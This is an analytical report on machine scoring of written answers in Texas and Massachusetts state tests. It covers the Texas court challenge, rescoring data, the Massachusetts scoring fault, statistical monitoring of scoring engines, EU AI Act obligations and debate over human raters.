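When Texas introduced machine scoring, some superintendents noticed a sharp rise in zeros on written answers. They suspected the scoring engine, while the state blamed a stricter rubric, according to NBC DFW's *Superintendents question automated grading system*. The 2024 data support the state on this point, because human raters gave more zeros for the quality of ideas than the engine did on all eight essay prompts in the random sample. In grade 5, for example, raters gave a zero to 47 percent of essays and the engine to 38 percent. These figures exclude essays that automatically got a zero under the rules for short or copied text.

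In August 2024 five school districts sued to stop Texas from using test results to rate schools, and 28 more joined them. They argued in their *Amended Petition for Declaratory Judgment and Application for Temporary Injunctive Relief* (2024) that the state had introduced computer scoring without ensuring that scores stayed valid and reliable. A trial court blocked the ratings, but the Fifteenth Court of Appeals reversed that decision in July 2025 in *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025).

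The districts lost because of the evidence and the limits of the court's power, and no court tested the engine's accuracy itself. The state brought testing experts, including Andrew Ho of Harvard, who testified that the engine did better than a second human reader would. The districts brought school administrators with examples of surprising results, but no testing expert. The court also noted that Texas law doesn't say whether people or machines should score the tests.

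Much of the districts' evidence came from rescoring, in which a person reads a disputed response again. In 2025 Dallas submitted 5,420 tests for rescoring and 35 percent received higher scores, according to The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). Statewide, about 21,600 of more than 3 million reading tests had been rescored by late July, and 28 percent of those rescored had changed scores.

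These percentages aren't error rates, because districts choose tests whose scores look too low and a rescored result can only rise or stay the same. Ordinary disagreement between the engine and raters would also produce many increases. In the 2024 study, the two gave different scores on the ideas trait for 41 to 51 percent of essays, though their average scores were similar. If people rescored essays chosen at random, roughly 20 to 25 percent would gain points on that trait alone.

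The third-grade results are harder to explain this way. Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring, and 85 percent received higher scores, nearly 40 percent of them by at least 4 points on a 10-point scale. Statewide, about 70 percent of rescored third-grade tests went up. In the 2024 data, the engine missed by two or more points on only about 7 percent of third-grade essays for each trait. Districts may have been good at finding the worst errors, or something may have gone wrong with that year's item. Rescoring a random sample of third-grade essays, with scores allowed to go down as well as up, would show which explanation is right.

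At one Dallas high school, rescoring raised the scores of 22 of the 59 tests submitted and moved seven students from failing to passing, which spared some of them a remedial class. But the state charges $50 when a score doesn't change, so a student's chance of a second reading depends partly on whether the district or a parent will risk the fee. Arlington's 2025 school ratings came out before the state had dealt with the district's 4,370 rescoring requests, the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported.

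Texas has since made some human rescoring automatic. A 2025 law, House Bill 8, requires people to rescore certain reading and writing tests starting in the 2027–28 school year. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*, the state began earlier, in December 2025, and raters now reread the essays of any student one point short of the next level.

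This rule directs rater time to students just below the pass mark rather than to responses the engine is unsure about. In the ten-item example without bias, about 930 of 10,000 students would fall within one point below the mark, including about 350 of the 570 whom the machine wrongly failed. If the machine scored each item 0.1 points too low, the rule would reach only about half of the wrongly failed students, because more of them would fall further below the mark. The rule does not catch students who pass by mistake.

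Simpler programs can evidently cause scoring errors on a large scale too. In 2026 another review raised the results of about 27,200 students. The Texas Tribune reported that none of the affected answers had gone through the scoring engine. They were words, numbers or short phrases that a computer had checked against fixed rules. Reviewers decided, for instance, that "ferst" could count as "first".

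### A failure in Massachusetts

In 2025, machine scoring gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays on Massachusetts state tests. The state education department blamed a temporary "technical issue," which it did not explain, and said it had fixed the problem by early August, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). The state's contractor, Cognia, rescored the affected essays and rechecked scores in randomly chosen batches.

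A teacher in Lowell found the problem by comparing students' essays with their preliminary scores. One essay had received 0 points out of 7, but a district official who reread it would have given it 6. As a regular check, the state also has people read 10 percent of the essays that the machine scores. If the wrongly scored essays were spread evenly, that check should have included about 140 of them.

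The errors affected those 140 essays, or 0.19 percent of the total, which is too few to be noticeable in averages. Even if each essay had lost 3 points, the statewide average would have fallen by less than 0.01 points, and QWK would hardly have changed. A programme can catch this type of fault by reviewing every large gap between a machine's score and a rater's, such as a 0 against a 6, and looking for what the affected essays have in common. The department didn't explain in its statement why its own check failed to raise an alarm.

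### Monitoring after launch

Student responses change after a fine-tuned model is trained. A new group of schools may join the test, or teachers may coach students to use phrases they believe earn points. Students may also write shorter answers on a field test that doesn't count than on a live one. Texas retrains its models during the test partly because of such changes. Human scores arrive slowly, however, so the retraining data come from the first students to finish. For the grade 10 essay, Cambium had only 6 percent of the random sample in time for retraining.

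The basic check is to keep sending a random sample of responses to raters for as long as the machine is in use. Low-confidence responses can't replace this sample, because they are chosen for being unusual. In the earlier example, the difference between the machine's and the rater's scores has a standard deviation of about 0.59 points. A good chance of detecting a new bias of 0.1 points then requires about 270 human-scored responses, and with fewer than about 140 the bias usually can't be distinguished from chance. Texas collected more than 30,000 responses per item in under two weeks, but a programme with 2,000 responses to an item and a 10 percent sample gets only 200 human-scored responses, enough for one weak check after everyone has finished. To detect the same bias against a group that makes up 5 percent of students, a random sample would need about 5,400 responses.

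Some warning signs take no rater time to monitor. A programme can track the average response length, the share of words that never occurred in training, the model's average confidence and the share of responses given each score. During the 2024 test, the Texas agency received four daily reports, which covered the number of responses on each route and the agreement on the random sample, the unusual responses and the low-confidence responses.

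When agreement between machine and human scores falls, the raters' standard may have changed rather than the students' responses. If current raters re-score some older responses and their scores differ on average from the originals, the standard has shifted. If not, the responses have probably changed. Retraining the model fixes a poor match with new responses, but if the raters' standard has shifted, retraining would build the new standard into the machine scores and make this year's results harder to compare with last year's.

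### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act treats automated scoring in education as high-risk because Annex III covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes at any level of education or vocational training. Suppliers must manage the systems' risks, examine the training data for bias, keep records, reach a suitable level of accuracy and design the systems so that people can oversee them.

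These duties don't apply yet. An amending law moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The law took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

Article 6 of the Act exempts some systems that only look for departures from earlier human decisions and don't replace the human judgement. The introduction to the Act gives the example of a program that checks whether a teacher has departed from an established grading pattern. A machine that checks raters' work could therefore be exempt from duties that apply to a machine whose scores count.

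Texas law requires an independent body to find, based on empirical evidence, that a test is valid and reliable before students take it. The Fifteenth Court of Appeals accepted that the state's own advisory committee of testing experts meets this requirement.

Professional guidelines call for more detail but have no legal force of their own. In its guidelines, ETS asks programmes for evidence to support each intended use of a score and a stated reason for each threshold. It also asks them to consider how a change in scoring affects the whole test, including what the test measures, and to choose groups for fairness checks that suit the test. ETS warns against using the guidelines as a checklist and leaves their application to professional judgement.

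### Assisting raters or replacing them

Few people in these disputes want machines to score everything with no human reading, so the argument is mostly about how much humans should read.

Supporters of wider machine scoring point to cost, speed and consistency. The Texas court described machine scoring as a necessity because lawmakers had required more written answers and results within 21 days without paying for the extra raters. In *Automated Scoring in International Large-Scale Assessments*, Jung (2024) makes the case for international surveys, using small neural networks trained on machine-translated responses to science items from 42 languages. Jung proposes first using machine scores in place of second raters, as a quality check, and expects them to replace human scoring later, which would let surveys include more open-ended items. Such surveys report results for countries, not individual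 students, so random errors largely average out, although a bias against one language would still distort a country's result.

Others want the machine to support human raters. Condor proposed using BERT to flag human scores for a second look. Massachusetts uses a form of this in grade 10, where a machine and a person each score every essay. In grades 3 to 8, the state relies on the machine's score and has people read 10 percent of the essays. After the 2025 errors, the Lowell official who had reread the essays questioned whether 10 percent was enough for high-stakes results. Dallas's superintendent also wanted changes to the Texas system, but not necessarily an end to machine scoring.

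In *STAAR rescoring issue highlights need to slow down, get testing bill right*, the Texas teachers' association ATPE criticises the state for adopting machine scoring to cut costs. *H.B. No. 5282*, filed in the Texas Legislature in March 2025, would have barred the state from using AI to score most written answers on its tests.

The estimated saving from machine scoring, $15 million to $20 million a year, comes to about $5 to $7 for each of the 3 million tests. A state that won't pay that for every student could still pay for two human readings of each essay that decides whether a student passes, whether the machine's score was above or below the passing mark.
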